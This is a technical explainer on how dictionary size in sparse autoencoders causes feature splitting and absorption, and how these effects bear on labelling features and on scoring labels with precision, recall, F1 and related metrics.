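The size of a dictionary affects what each feature fires on and what it does to the output. One feature in a small dictionary can become a dozen in a larger one, each firing on part of what the original covered. Researchers call this feature splitting. Because of it, a label can be right for one dictionary and wrong for another, even when both come from the same layer of the same model.

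### How features split

In the best-known example, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a very small language model. The model had learned to recognise base64, which writes files as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. A dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, which seemed to fire on every token of a base64 string. A dictionary of 4,096 features had three, and one of 16,384 had many more.

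Two of the three features were easy to label, since one activated more on letters and the other on digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found readable text. "Base64" was a good label for the original feature. It is also true of the three that replaced it, but its precision is low for each, because each doesn't activate on much of the base64 that activates the other two.

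In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million.

Splitting can change a label's level of abstraction as well as its breadth. In their smaller dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found features that fired on a single token wherever it appeared, such as "P" at the start of "Pattern". Larger dictionaries instead had many features for "P", each of which fired only in a particular context. A label naming the token alone suited the original feature, but the features that replaced it need labels that name both the token and the context.

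Splitting a feature can also make a lexical label better. The invented feature from earlier fires 1,000 times, 690 of them on "forever". Suppose that in a larger dictionary, one new feature fires in those 690 cases and another fires in the remaining 310. The label "the word 'forever'" had a recall of 69% for the original feature. For the first new feature, its recall is 100% and its precision is still 98.6%. The right label for that feature is now the word rather than the idea, although the model hasn't changed.

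### Why sparsity rewards splitting

SAE training penalises feature activity, so it favours a dictionary that can describe each token with fewer active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, and two of them fire on a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine features can have one for each combination, so only "blue square" fires.

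The saving shows up directly in the training objective given earlier, which charges $z_i\,\|w_i\|$ for each active feature. Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles. Describing a blue square with both costs $1 + 1 = 2$. A single feature pointing along their sum rebuilds exactly the same vector for

$$\|w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}}\| = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

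The combined feature never has a larger sparsity penalty than the separate features, because the length of a sum can't exceed the sum of the lengths. Dictionary size limits splitting. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate features but 100 combined ones, so a small dictionary doesn't have room for many combinations.

Dorrell (2026) proves in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a "dog" feature that fires on every dog and a "labrador" feature that fires only on labradors. One stable arrangement is a separate feature for each breed. Another is a "labrador" feature alongside a "dogs other than labradors" feature. This second arrangement is a case of feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) study in *A is for Absorption*.

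Dorrell's proof concerns an idealised version of SAE training, but a real SAE behaved as the proof predicts. Among 3,700 features from GPT-2 Small, Dorrell found no pair that broke the condition on text like the SAE's training data. So the disappearance of "dog" from a larger dictionary is not evidence that the model lacks the general concept, because the training objective would have removed the feature whether or not the model had the concept.

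### When a combination deserves its own feature

Using fewer active features doesn't always make a description simpler. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) proposes choosing the dictionary that describes the activations in the fewest bits, a criterion called minimum description length (MDL).

In a simple example, two properties, A and B, are each present or absent. An SAE can give each property its own unit, and both units fire when A and B occur together. It can instead use three units that never fire together, one each for "A without B", "B without A" and "A and B". Both versions rebuild the activations equally well.

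Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be how often each property occurs, and $p_{AB}$ how often they occur together. The average number of active units per token is then:

$$L_0^{\text{two}} = p_A + p_B \qquad\qquad L_0^{\text{three}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

Three units are always sparser if A and B ever occur together. The number of bits needed to report which units are on is a different matter. A unit that is on with probability $p$ takes an average of $H(p)$ bits:

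$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Adding up the units gives the two description lengths:

$$DL^{\text{two}} = H(p_A) + H(p_B)$$

$$DL^{\text{three}} = H(p_A - p_{AB}) + H(p_B - p_{AB}) + H(p_{AB})$$

Here is what happens if A and B each occur on 10% of tokens.

| A and B occur together on | Active units: two | Active units: three | Bits: two | Bits: three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as chance predicts | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
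| 5% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.938 | 0.685 |

When the properties are unrelated, two units give the shorter description, though three would still have the lower sparsity penalty. Three units give the shorter description once A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens, or a quarter of the times that either occurs. By this standard, a feature for "the" in mathematical prose is worthwhile only if "the" and mathematics occur together often enough.

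The choice affects the labels too. In the 5% case, the unit for "A without B" fires on only half of the tokens where A is present. If someone looked at its activating texts and labelled it "A", the label would have perfect recall but 50% precision.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also estimate the bits per token for GPT-2 activations at different dictionary sizes. A typical SAE with 25,000 features needs about 1,405 bits, while sending the raw activations takes 5,376. They give 13,993 bits for the extreme case of one feature for every possible 128-token text, but they seem to have multiplied two quantities that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than the typical SAE needs, but by a much smaller margin.

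Their experiment with handwritten digits illustrates the trade-off. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error. The narrow ones learned small fragments of digits, and the widest learned what looked like whole digits copied from the data. The SAE that gave the shortest description had features for pen strokes, which are probably close to what a person would have chosen. Digits are much simpler than language, though, so the shortest description of a language model's activations may not be as easy to name.

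### Whether the finest features are the real ones

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features. On this view, a small dictionary merges similar features, while larger dictionaries split them and get closer to the ideal set. "San Francisco" would then be a rough label for eleven or more real features.

The best evidence for this is that narrower features can have different effects. In the small model, a general feature for "the" in mathematical writing promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". A narrower version for machine learning promoted "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". Training favors these distinctions because they help the model predict the next word.

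The other view is that narrow features are often combinations of simpler ones, like "blue square", and appear because the SAE's training rewards such combinations. Bricken and colleagues found that features merged as well as split when the dictionary grew. This partly supports the view, because if larger dictionaries only divided broad features into their true parts, each narrow feature should come from just one broad feature.

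Dorrell's analysis also counts against the idea of an ideal set of features at unlimited dictionary size. With enough features, an optimal dictionary can give every data point its own feature, except that points lying in the same direction from a central point can share one. Their labels would be something like "the fourth word of this particular sentence", and few people would want such features in an ideal set.

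Features don't always keep splitting as the dictionary grows. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested dictionaries from half to sixteen times the size of the hidden layer, using small networks trained on three simple logical tasks. The number of features levelled off with a moderate sparsity penalty but kept growing across the whole range with a weak one. A stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the features are the right ones, and language has no known list of tasks to check them against.

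### Stitching dictionaries together

Leask and colleagues tested both views by moving features between dictionaries. They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, and also used two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Their method, which they call stitching, adds a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the feature supplies information that the smaller SAE was missing. If it rises, the smaller SAE already had most of that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

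Testing every combination would take too long, so cosine similarity serves as a shortcut. A feature counts as new if its decoder direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (about 43%) were new compared with the smallest. One fired on "make sure", and the closest features in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE was noticeably worse at reconstructing activations where this feature fired.

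A finer version of an old feature can keep part of the old label, but a new feature needs its own. Templeton and colleagues found both kinds near their San Francisco feature. The two larger dictionaries had finer San Francisco features, and also a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest dictionary. A labeller could easily mistake the earthquake features for finer San Francisco features.

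Some finer features also resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as one would expect of combinations. To decompose them, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They used 2,304 meta-features to describe the 49,152 features of a large GPT-2 dictionary, with about four meta-features active for each feature.

| Feature | Labels of the meta-features that make it up |
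|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists; famous people; space and astronomy; Germany; electricity; words starting with a capital E |
| Rugby | sports activities; words starting with "R"; Ireland; sports leagues |
| Android | mobile phones; operating systems; Californian cities |

These parts are at different levels of abstraction. The Einstein feature is about as conceptual as a feature for a person can be, yet one of its parts is about spelling. So a conceptual label can be right for a feature that also has a lexical component, and that component could explain some of the cases where the feature fires on text that doesn't fit the label.

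A list of a feature's parts doesn't make a good label, however, because most of the Einstein list would also fit Paul Ehrlich, the German scientist who developed an early treatment for syphilis. Leask and colleagues checked the decompositions by giving GPT-4o mini the labels of a feature's parts and asking it to choose the feature's own label from five. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the four wrong answers came from random features, and it is much easier to tell Einstein from rugby than from another physicist.

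The meta-SAE also explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The remaining 45% could contain whatever is specific to Einstein, or it could just be error from using a small dictionary.

That leftover matters because it is the only part of a combined direction that could have an effect of its own. If a "blue square" direction is exactly the sum of "blue" and "square", adding it does the same thing as adding the other two, so no steering experiment can tell whether the model treats it as a unit. Being able to read a combination from the activations doesn't show that the model uses it, either. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that even suitable random networks make it possible to read off whether any two inputs are both present, and nothing in a random network has learned to use that information.

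Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible features. Their evidence supports this well for the models they studied, though they didn't test dictionaries as large as Anthropic's. We also don't have to take the same view of every feature. The base64 features for letters and digits differ in what they predict next, which is a good reason to keep them separate, but "blue square" may just be a convenient abbreviation.

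### Siblings with labels that don't separate them

A large dictionary has many features with closely related meanings, so their labels need to distinguish them, which automatic labels often fail to do. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found five features about coffee in a dictionary of about 32,000 features for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. For each feature's label, they chose ten words or phrases that should fit it better than the other labels, such as "WiFi" and "Coffeehouse playlist" for the café feature and "Pinot Noir" and "Cold brew" for the drinks feature.

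The table gives each feature's total response to each set of words, after rescaling. If the labels distinguished the features, the highest values would lie on the diagonal.

| Feature's label, shortened | Drinks words | General coffee words | Experience words | Café words | Culture words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
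| coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
| coffee's cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

Only the café feature responded most to its own words. Comparing the features on one set of words at a time, down each column, is arguably fairer, since some sets activate nearly every feature more strongly. By that comparison, two of the five sets had their strongest effect on the right feature, while matching labels to features at random would get one right on average.

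This test was small, and using words without context was bound to misrepresent some features. The drinks feature fired mainly after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank". It fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself. A label such as "the thing drunk, after 'cup of' or 'drank'" would have distinguished it from the other four features. The automatic labels made all five look like variations on one topic, although at least one was tracking a construction.

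The usual labelling method makes this mistake likely because it gives the labelling model the texts for only one feature at a time. Those texts don't show that four other features also fire on espresso, so nothing prompts the model to produce a more specific label.

*SAEExplainer* measures how often features with little in common get similar labels. He, Zhao and colleagues took 2,000 features from another layer of the same model and compared them in pairs. They took the 10% of pairs whose decoder directions were least similar, and counted a collision when a pair's labels were among the most similar 10% of all label pairs.

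| Labels | Distant pairs that collide | Average similarity of distant labels |
|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, default | 15.9% | 0.475 |
| Neuronpedia, written by Claude | 6.7% | 0.406 |
| SAEExplainer | 3.7% | 0.383 |

Labels can collide even when their wording isn't nearly identical. For example, Neuronpedia described a feature for HTML and CSS as "technical terms related to web development and design", and a feature for database code as "technical terms related to databases and software development". Both labels are vague, but a reader could tell them apart.

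The default labels still did worse than chance. They collided for 15.9% of distant pairs, when 10% would collide if the similarity of two labels had nothing to do with the similarity of their features. Part of the reason may be that some of the least similar directions point opposite ways, and opposites often share a subject.

This measure covers only distant features, so it can't show whether labels distinguish the similar features that splitting produces. In a relevant example from the paper, two neighbouring features fired on forms of the verb "to have". SAEExplainer labelled one "has" and the other "have" and "had", while Neuronpedia labelled the first "phrases indicating possession or ownership" and the second as instances of the word "have". From Neuronpedia's labels, a reader would conclude that the first feature responds to an idea and the second to a word, when the main difference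 seems to be the verb form.

### Naming a feature against its siblings

A labeller working with a large dictionary should find a feature's siblings before naming it. The features with the nearest decoder directions are the obvious candidates. The labeller can run all of them on the same texts, group the texts by which feature fires most strongly, and describe what distinguishes each group. For the base64 features, this gives the labels "letters in base64", "digits in base64" and "base64 that encodes readable text".

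To check the labels, someone else can read them alongside a new sentence and predict which of the sibling features will fire most. Whole sentences are better than single words for this, as the drinks feature shows. If nobody can find a difference between the features, "one of five coffee features, difference unknown" is a more useful label than "coffee's cultural significance", which could lead the reader to look for a distinction that may not exist.

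A feature's siblings can change with the corpus. Dorrell found a GPT-2 feature that fires on stray spaces in ordinary web text and another that fires on islands and beaches. In program code, the first fires on indentation and the second on nested indentation, so the first is active whenever the second is. The comparison should therefore use the kind of text where people will rely on the label.

### Stating the dictionary size

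A label should also come with the dictionary size, model, layer and sparsity setting. The label "San Francisco" means something different when the dictionary has one feature about the city than when it has eleven. A monitor that relied on only one of those eleven features could miss most mentions of the city.

A dictionary's stated size can be misleading because some features never fire. In Templeton and colleagues' three dictionaries, about 2%, 35% and 65% of features didn't fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million working features, so the largest dictionary was effectively about 11 times the size of the smallest, not 32 times. The number of San Francisco features grew by about the same factor, though that's only one example.

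Features within one dictionary don't all split to the same degree. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training text nearly always had their own feature, while rarely mentioned ones often had none. Claude could list all of London's boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them, so finding a feature for one borough doesn't mean that its neighbours have one too.

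Dictionary size also affects comparisons between models. Liu and Deng note that a smaller share of features tends to pass a fixed threshold when the dictionary is larger. If two features split the role of one, each may score too low to pass, even though together they do the same job. A lower pass rate is therefore weak evidence that a model's features are less meaningful.

### Grouping features under a broader name

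Narrow labels give more detail than a broad question needs. Someone who wants to know whether a model represented a prompt as being about Texas doesn't need to know which of a dozen Texas features fired.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* deals with this by grouping related features into "supernodes" in its attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph has a supernode called "Texas" that leads to another called "say Austin". Each contains several features with narrower labels.

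Features grouped under one label should have similar effects as well as similar inputs. There is good reason to give the three Qwen recipe features a shared label, since only suppressing them together spoiled the recipes. Similar wording in the features' labels is a much weaker reason to group them. Grouping the five coffee labels under "coffee", for example, would include the feature that fires on "cup of poison".

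Training a smaller dictionary can give broad features without any grouping, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Matryoshka SAEs combine nested dictionaries of several sizes, trained together. With ordinary SAEs, it often makes sense to find the general subject in the small dictionary first and then use the large one for details. Bricken and colleagues did this with base64, and they would have had trouble understanding the third base64 feature if they hadn't already known what the other two had in common.

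## Broad labels with unexplained exceptions

When a dictionary grows, a general feature may remain but stop firing on some inputs that fit its label. For example, a feature that fires on most words starting with S may stay silent on "short", because a feature for that word already carries the information about its first letter. Chanin and colleagues presented this problem as "feature absorption" at a 2024 workshop and later extended the work.

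### The first-letter experiment

Spelling is useful for finding gaps because anyone can check which words start with S. Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by a few completed examples, and recorded the activations on the word being spelled ("dog" in this case). They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the first letter from those activations. For each letter, they then looked for the SAE feature closest to the probe's direction.

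In a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 3, one feature was a clear candidate for detecting words that start with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.81. It didn't fire on "short", but a feature for "short", "SHORT" and other variants of the word did.

The "short" feature supplied the missing letter. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the S feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Removing it affected the model's answer far more than removing any other feature. After the researchers took the S component out of its direction, removing the feature no longer had a significant effect.

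Absorption therefore makes two labels misleading. "Starts with S" has imperfect precision, and "the word 'short'" correctly describes what makes the other feature fire but omits part of its effect. Someone trying to explain how the model spelled "short" might find no active feature with a label about spelling.

### Why training rewards the gap

Suppose the model represents "starts with S" and "short" with directions $f_S$ and $f_{\text{short}}$, which are at right angles and have length 1. On the word "short", the activation vector is $f_S + f_{\text{short}}$. Chanin and colleagues use a number $\delta$, from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption, to describe a family of possible SAEs:

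$$w_S = f_S \qquad\qquad w_{\text{short}} = f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S$$

On the word "short", the two features have strengths $z_S = 1-\delta$ and $z_{\text{short}} = 1$. The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$:

$$(1-\delta)f_S + (f_{\text{short}} + \delta f_S) = f_S + f_{\text{short}}$$

The sparsity cost does change. Chanin and colleagues add up the strengths, which gives $2-\delta$, so full absorption halves the cost from 2 to 1. The training objective given earlier also multiplies each strength by the length of the feature's direction, which makes the saving smaller:

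$$(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$$

This keeps falling, from 2 to about 1.41, so full absorption still gives the lowest penalty. The penalty on other S-words stays the same.

Absorption also appeared in a toy model with four invented features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but not when a specific feature occurred only alongside a more general one. In more realistic versions, absorption was often partial. When the general feature varied in strength, its latent typically still fired on the shared cases, but at about 0.22 instead of 1. When the specific feature occasionally occurred alone, the latent fired at 0.67 on the shared cases. A labeller who counts any activation above zero as firing would miss this weakening, but a monitor with a higher threshold could fail on those cases.

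### How often absorption happens

The absorption rate is the share of tokens that are absorbed, out of those whose first letter the probe identifies correctly. A token counts as absorbed if the main features for its letter are all inactive and one other feature, pointing partly in the probe's direction, clearly has the largest effect on the model's answer. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which other features absorb three of ten S-words, for a rate of 30%.

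Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reports absorption rates of 49% for BatchTopK, a common kind of SAE, and 5% for a Matryoshka SAE. Both dictionaries had about 65,000 features, with an average of 40 active per token.

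The original measure probably underestimates absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and absorption spread across several features. But first letters are an unusually hard test, because every word with its own feature is a possible exception, so 49% isn't a good estimate for other labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) treats the absorption rate as a diagnostic for one specific failure rather than a measure of an SAE's overall quality.

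Features for meanings can have gaps too. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs on a small model of children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in a dictionary of 1,000 features did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. The counterpart's label is therefore a general concept with an exception for a single word.

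### Why the gap is hard to see and to name

If a feature generally fires on words that start with S but not on "short", the label "starts with S" is inaccurate. "Starts with S, except 'short'" is more accurate but unnatural, and a complete list of exceptions could be very long. The texts that activate the feature most strongly fit both labels equally well. Sampling from the whole activation range doesn't reveal the exceptions either, because the feature never fires on them.

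Random texts that don't activate the feature rarely help either. Even searching neighbouring features for near misses could fail, because the direction of the "short" feature points only slightly towards S.

The reliable method is to measure the label's precision directly, which is easy for first letters because a model's vocabulary is a finite list. Nobody has a complete list of deceptive statements, so a feature labelled "deception" could fail to activate on some that no one has thought to test.

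### When a dictionary can keep both features

Dorrell proves that an optimal dictionary can't have both a "dog" feature and a "labrador" feature. The proof relies on a condition for features to be stable, meaning that no small change to them would reduce the training loss. The condition compares the angle between two features' directions with one feature's activity while the other is inactive.

Take features $d$ and $e$, each of which is sometimes silent. Let $\mu_e$ be the average strength of $e$ over all tokens, including those where it is zero. For every token on which $d$ is silent, calculate:

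$$u_e = \frac{z_e}{\mu_e} - 1$$

This is −1 if $e$ is inactive too, and positive if $e$ is above its average. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two decoder directions, the pair can be stable only if $-\cos\theta$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $u_e$. For a whole dictionary, each token gives a point with one coordinate per feature, and the range becomes the convex hull of those points, which is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them.

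Let $d$ be "dog" and $e$ be "labrador". "Labrador" is inactive whenever "dog" is, so $u_e$ is always −1. This forces $\cos\theta = 1$, which means the two features have the same direction and aren't really separate.

Replacing "dog" with "dogs other than labradors" solves the problem. Suppose the labrador feature fires on 1% of tokens with a strength of 1, so its average is 0.01. When the new feature is inactive, $u_e$ is −1 on most tokens but $1/0.01 - 1 = 99$ on labradors. Since $-\cos\theta$ is always between −1 and 1, any angle now satisfies this condition. An optimal dictionary can contain both features because absorption makes them mutually exclusive.

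Leaving out the labrador feature also causes a problem, because a related condition would then force the "dog" direction to tilt towards labradors, even if the model represents the two at right angles. The label "dog" could describe the feature's inputs perfectly while the feature's effect on the output was slightly biased.

The condition depends on the range of activations, not how often each value occurs. One labrador token on which "dog" is inactive would usually be enough to satisfy it, so features that are almost nested can survive. Dorrell's failure to find violations among GPT-2 features is less impressive because stray firings make the condition easy to pass. Features can still fail it, as the same SAE's did on French and German Wikipedia. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a pair to be stable.

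### Treating concepts as sets of inputs

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature as the set of inputs it fires on. Labelling a feature then means finding a human concept whose set matches the feature's. On this account, a feature with gaps has a definite set, but people may have no word for that set.

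An ordinary ReLU feature fires on one side of a flat boundary in the activation space. It can match a concept exactly only if that boundary separates every example of the concept from everything else. Requiring several features to fire at once gives a region with several flat sides, which can match a concept even when other concepts surround it. This still fails if something else lies inside the convex hull of the concept's examples.

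Zhang and colleagues tested such combinations on invented data, photographs and restaurant and shop reviews from Yelp. The table gives F1 scores.

| Concept | Kind of SAE | One feature | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| invented cluster surrounded by others | ReLU | 0.41 | 0.89 with seven features |
| the same cluster | Top-K | 0.44 | 0.96 with three |
| photographs of tench, a fish | ReLU | 0.45 | 0.77 with five |
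| sentences from one-star reviews | ReLU | 0.54 | 0.59 with three |

Combining features isn't always better than using one. For 12 of the 15 photograph and review concepts, a single Top-K feature had the best score from either kind of SAE. Requiring more features to fire can't repair absorption either, because it only removes inputs. To fill a gap, the group has to count as active when any of its features fires.

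In Gemma 2 2B, a simple rule could describe where two features fired together, with an F1 above 0.7, in 31% of cases. For example, a feature for forms of "add" and another for sorting verbs overlapped on "add", "insert" and "delete". Where one feature fired and the other didn't, a rule worked in only 1 to 4% of cases. This suggests that labels of the form "A, except B" will rarely turn into a natural description.

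Zhang and colleagues also repeated the first-letter experiment with 36 SAEs. For each letter, they took the narrowest feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter, and only 5% of these features closely matched the letter. Most were too broad. The feature for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so "b near the start" would be a better label than "starts with b". The 70% requirement rules out features with very large gaps, which may be one reason broad features were so common.

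In one dictionary of about 4,000 features, the feature for tokens starting with S failed to fire on 682 such tokens. A feature for the fragment "st" fired on 306 of those, but it also fired on "estanding". Zhang and colleagues conclude that absorption can come from overlapping concepts rather than a strict hierarchy. They report that for 99.99% of absorbing features, the set of tokens the feature fired on neither contained the general feature's set nor lay inside it. This result is almost automatic, because an absorbing feature fires where the general one doesn't. Their finding that about half the tokens on which absorbing features fired didn't start with the relevant letter is better evidence.

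In Top-K SAEs, the general feature usually had a positive score on absorbed tokens but missed the cutoff. A labeller can therefore find some of these gaps by looking for inputs where a feature nearly fired.

### Measuring gaps without a label

A feature can fail to fire on text that fits its label either because the label is wrong or because the feature is unreliable. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) separate these causes by testing the feature without using its label. They define feature sensitivity as the rate at which a feature fires on new texts similar to those that activate it. The measure of the same name described earlier uses paraphrases of the original texts instead.

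For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 activating texts and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of those ten that activate it. To check whether texts failed to activate the feature because they were badly written, people compared 62 of the failed texts with the originals without knowing their source. They rated 79% indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% for real activating texts.

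A high automatic interpretability score for a label doesn't guarantee that the feature fires reliably. In a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, sensitivity was high for most of the 2,061 features tested but ranged from 0 to 1. Of the 1,347 features with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6%) fired on half the new texts or fewer, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

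Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The comparison leaves out rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own texts. These exclusions removed 51% of features from the smaller dictionaries and 79% from the larger ones, so the averages describe the simpler features in each. The decline still persisted with different cutoffs and after adjusting for how often features fire. *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of SAE tests, similarly found that larger dictionaries generally made individual features more interpretable but could isolate concepts less well.

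Tian and colleagues also found that sensitivity rose when more features were active. Huang and colleagues' paraphrase results for GPT-2 match neither this rise nor the decline with dictionary size. The studies used different models and tests, so it isn't safe to assume either pattern for a new SAE.

Ten texts are also too few to find small gaps. If a feature doesn't fire on 5% of the inputs that fit its pattern, it still has a 60% chance of firing on all ten.

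### What to write on the label

Adding exceptions to a label works best when a few of them account for most of the misses. In the dictionary where the S feature missed 682 tokens, the label "starts with S, except many words containing 'st'" would cover up to 45% of them. Listing the other 376 individually would make the label too long to be useful to most readers.

A group label makes sense when a few features clearly divide the same pattern. Chanin and colleagues found one feature for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L" at the start of a token. Using both raised the F1 score for the letter by about 0.08, while each further feature added less than 0.01. Absorption can be spread across many more features. In some of the SAEs that Zhang and colleagues studied, each absorbing feature accounted for only about 1% of the general feature's misses, and all of them together accounted for 50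 to 71%. Adding dozens of such features to the label would improve its recall but lower its precision, because they would also bring in many words that start with other letters.

For most features, the best choice is the clean label with its measured precision and any large exceptions, such as "starts with S; fires on 80% of S-words in web text; silent on 'short'". The kind of text matters because a feature that missed only "she" and "said" would look almost perfect on a vocabulary list but miss a lot in a novel. It also helps to say how many of the missed cases activate a related feature, because the total share of misses was a poor guide to absorption in the first-letter tests, with a correlation of 0.15.

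Someone who needs to catch every case should consider not using the feature. No SAE feature matched the linear probe at recognising first letters, so a probe is probably the better option if there are enough labelled examples to train one.

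## Scoring formulas that favour broad or narrow labels

The label with the higher precision is often not the one with the higher recall. For the invented "forever" feature, the narrow label, "the word 'forever'", has higher precision, and the broad label, "endless duration", has higher recall. Researchers usually want a single score to rank labels or compare labelling methods, and the formula they choose can determine which of the two labels scores higher.

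### Two lists and a formula

These scores all compare two lists. The first, $a$, gives the feature's activation on each input. The second, $c$, gives 1 for each input that fits the label, 0 for each that doesn't, and a number in between if the rater is unsure. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that evaluation methods from 19 studies fit this description, even though they look very different. For instance, checking whether a label matches a feature's strongest examples measures only recall.

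If both lists contain only ones and zeros, every input belongs to one of four groups:

| | Feature fires | Feature is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label fits | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Label doesn't fit | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Some papers treat the feature as a prediction of the label instead, which swaps FP with FN and therefore precision with recall. It's worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing its numbers with another paper's.

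Three common scores use only these counts:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN} \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

$$\text{Balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN}+\frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of inputs where the label fits and the feature fires, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. Since $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, IoU and $F_1$ always rank labels in the same order. Balanced accuracy is the average of the label's accuracy on inputs where the feature fires and its accuracy on inputs where the feature doesn't fire.

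Correlation can also use the strength of each activation. With $n$ inputs, means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, it is:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Cosine similarity is the same calculation without subtracting the means. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is for labels that can fit to a degree. One takes each value in $c$ as a cutoff, from the strictest to the loosest, and works out the precision $P_j$ and recall $R_j$ at each:

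$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \sum_j (R_j - R_{j-1})\,P_j$$

Finally, the mean activation difference is the feature's average activation on inputs that fit the label, minus its average on the rest.

### Scoring the "forever" feature

Oikarinen and colleagues introduce the problem with an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. They test it on six pictures, which show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

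| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall gives "animal" the same score as the correct label, "pet", and precision gives "dog" and "cat" the same score as "pet". Only IoU scores "pet" above all the others.

The "forever" feature is a more realistic case because no label fits it perfectly. To show the extremes, we can add a very narrow label, "'forever' in capitals", and a very broad one, "expressions of time". Suppose that 20 of the 700 "forever" tokens are in capitals and that the feature fires on all 20. Suppose also that 20,000 tokens are expressions of time, including all 1,000 on which the feature fires.

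| Score | "FOREVER" in capitals | the word "forever" | expressions of endless duration | expressions of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 100% | 98.6% | 38% | 5% |
| Recall | 2% | 69% | 95% | 100% |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| IoU | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Correlation | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| AUPRC | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Balanced accuracy | 51% | 84.5% | 97.4% | 99.0% |
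| Mean activation difference | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

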